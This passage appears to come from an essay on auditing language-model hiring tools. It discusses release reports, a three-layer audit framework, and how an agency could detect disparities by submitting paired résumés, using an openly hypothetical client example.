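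The bill would also help vendors decide when to retest. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A vendor could retest whenever a report comes out, though it would not learn of smaller updates this way.

### Three layers of audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures and lines of responsibility. A model audit tests the model before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. Each is supposed to inform the others, so that, for example, an application's auditor can use a weakness found in the model to decide what to look for.

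The proposal suits the example chain because each audit takes place at the company that has the relevant information. A developer can open its internal records to an auditor, and a vendor knows what its product is for. Vendors also don't each have to repeat the same tests of the same model. Illinois's law resembles a governance audit limited to catastrophic risk, and New York's resembles an application audit limited to selection rates. Neither law requires the model audit in between, although the EU Act makes developers document their evaluations.

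The main weakness is that each part can pass its audit while the combined system fails, as with Dwork and Ilvento's systems made of fair parts. In the invented results, the gap appeared only under Client B's settings. Those settings belong to a fourth layer unless the application audit covers every customer's configuration. Few vendors would pay for an audit that broad, and a vendor with 60 customers may not know what those customers have typed into the criteria box.

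Mökander and colleagues accept that the three audits have to be coordinated, and they present auditing as a way to manage only some of the risks. But in a commercial chain, nobody has the job of coordinating the audits. The developer has thousands of customers and no contract with the agency. The vendor can pass on the developer's findings, but it has little reason to advertise a weakness. Each auditor reports to the business that hired it, and none has to check whether the three reports together show that the decision about any one applicant is fair.

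Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every party cooperated fully, no single one could see enough to audit the integrated system. They are right that no party could fully explain a result, since none holds the training data, the system prompt and the client's text at once. But the agency can still detect a disparity by submitting paired résumés through its own account and comparing how the whole system treats them.

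The agency still can't repair the layers it doesn't control, but the results for each layer show whom to contact. If the gap comes from the model, the vendor has to compensate for it in its own instructions, switch to another model or persuade the developer to act. In the hypothetical case, the gap came from an instruction that the agency had typed for Client B, so a recruiter could delete the instruction that afternoon and run the 1,000 pairs again.
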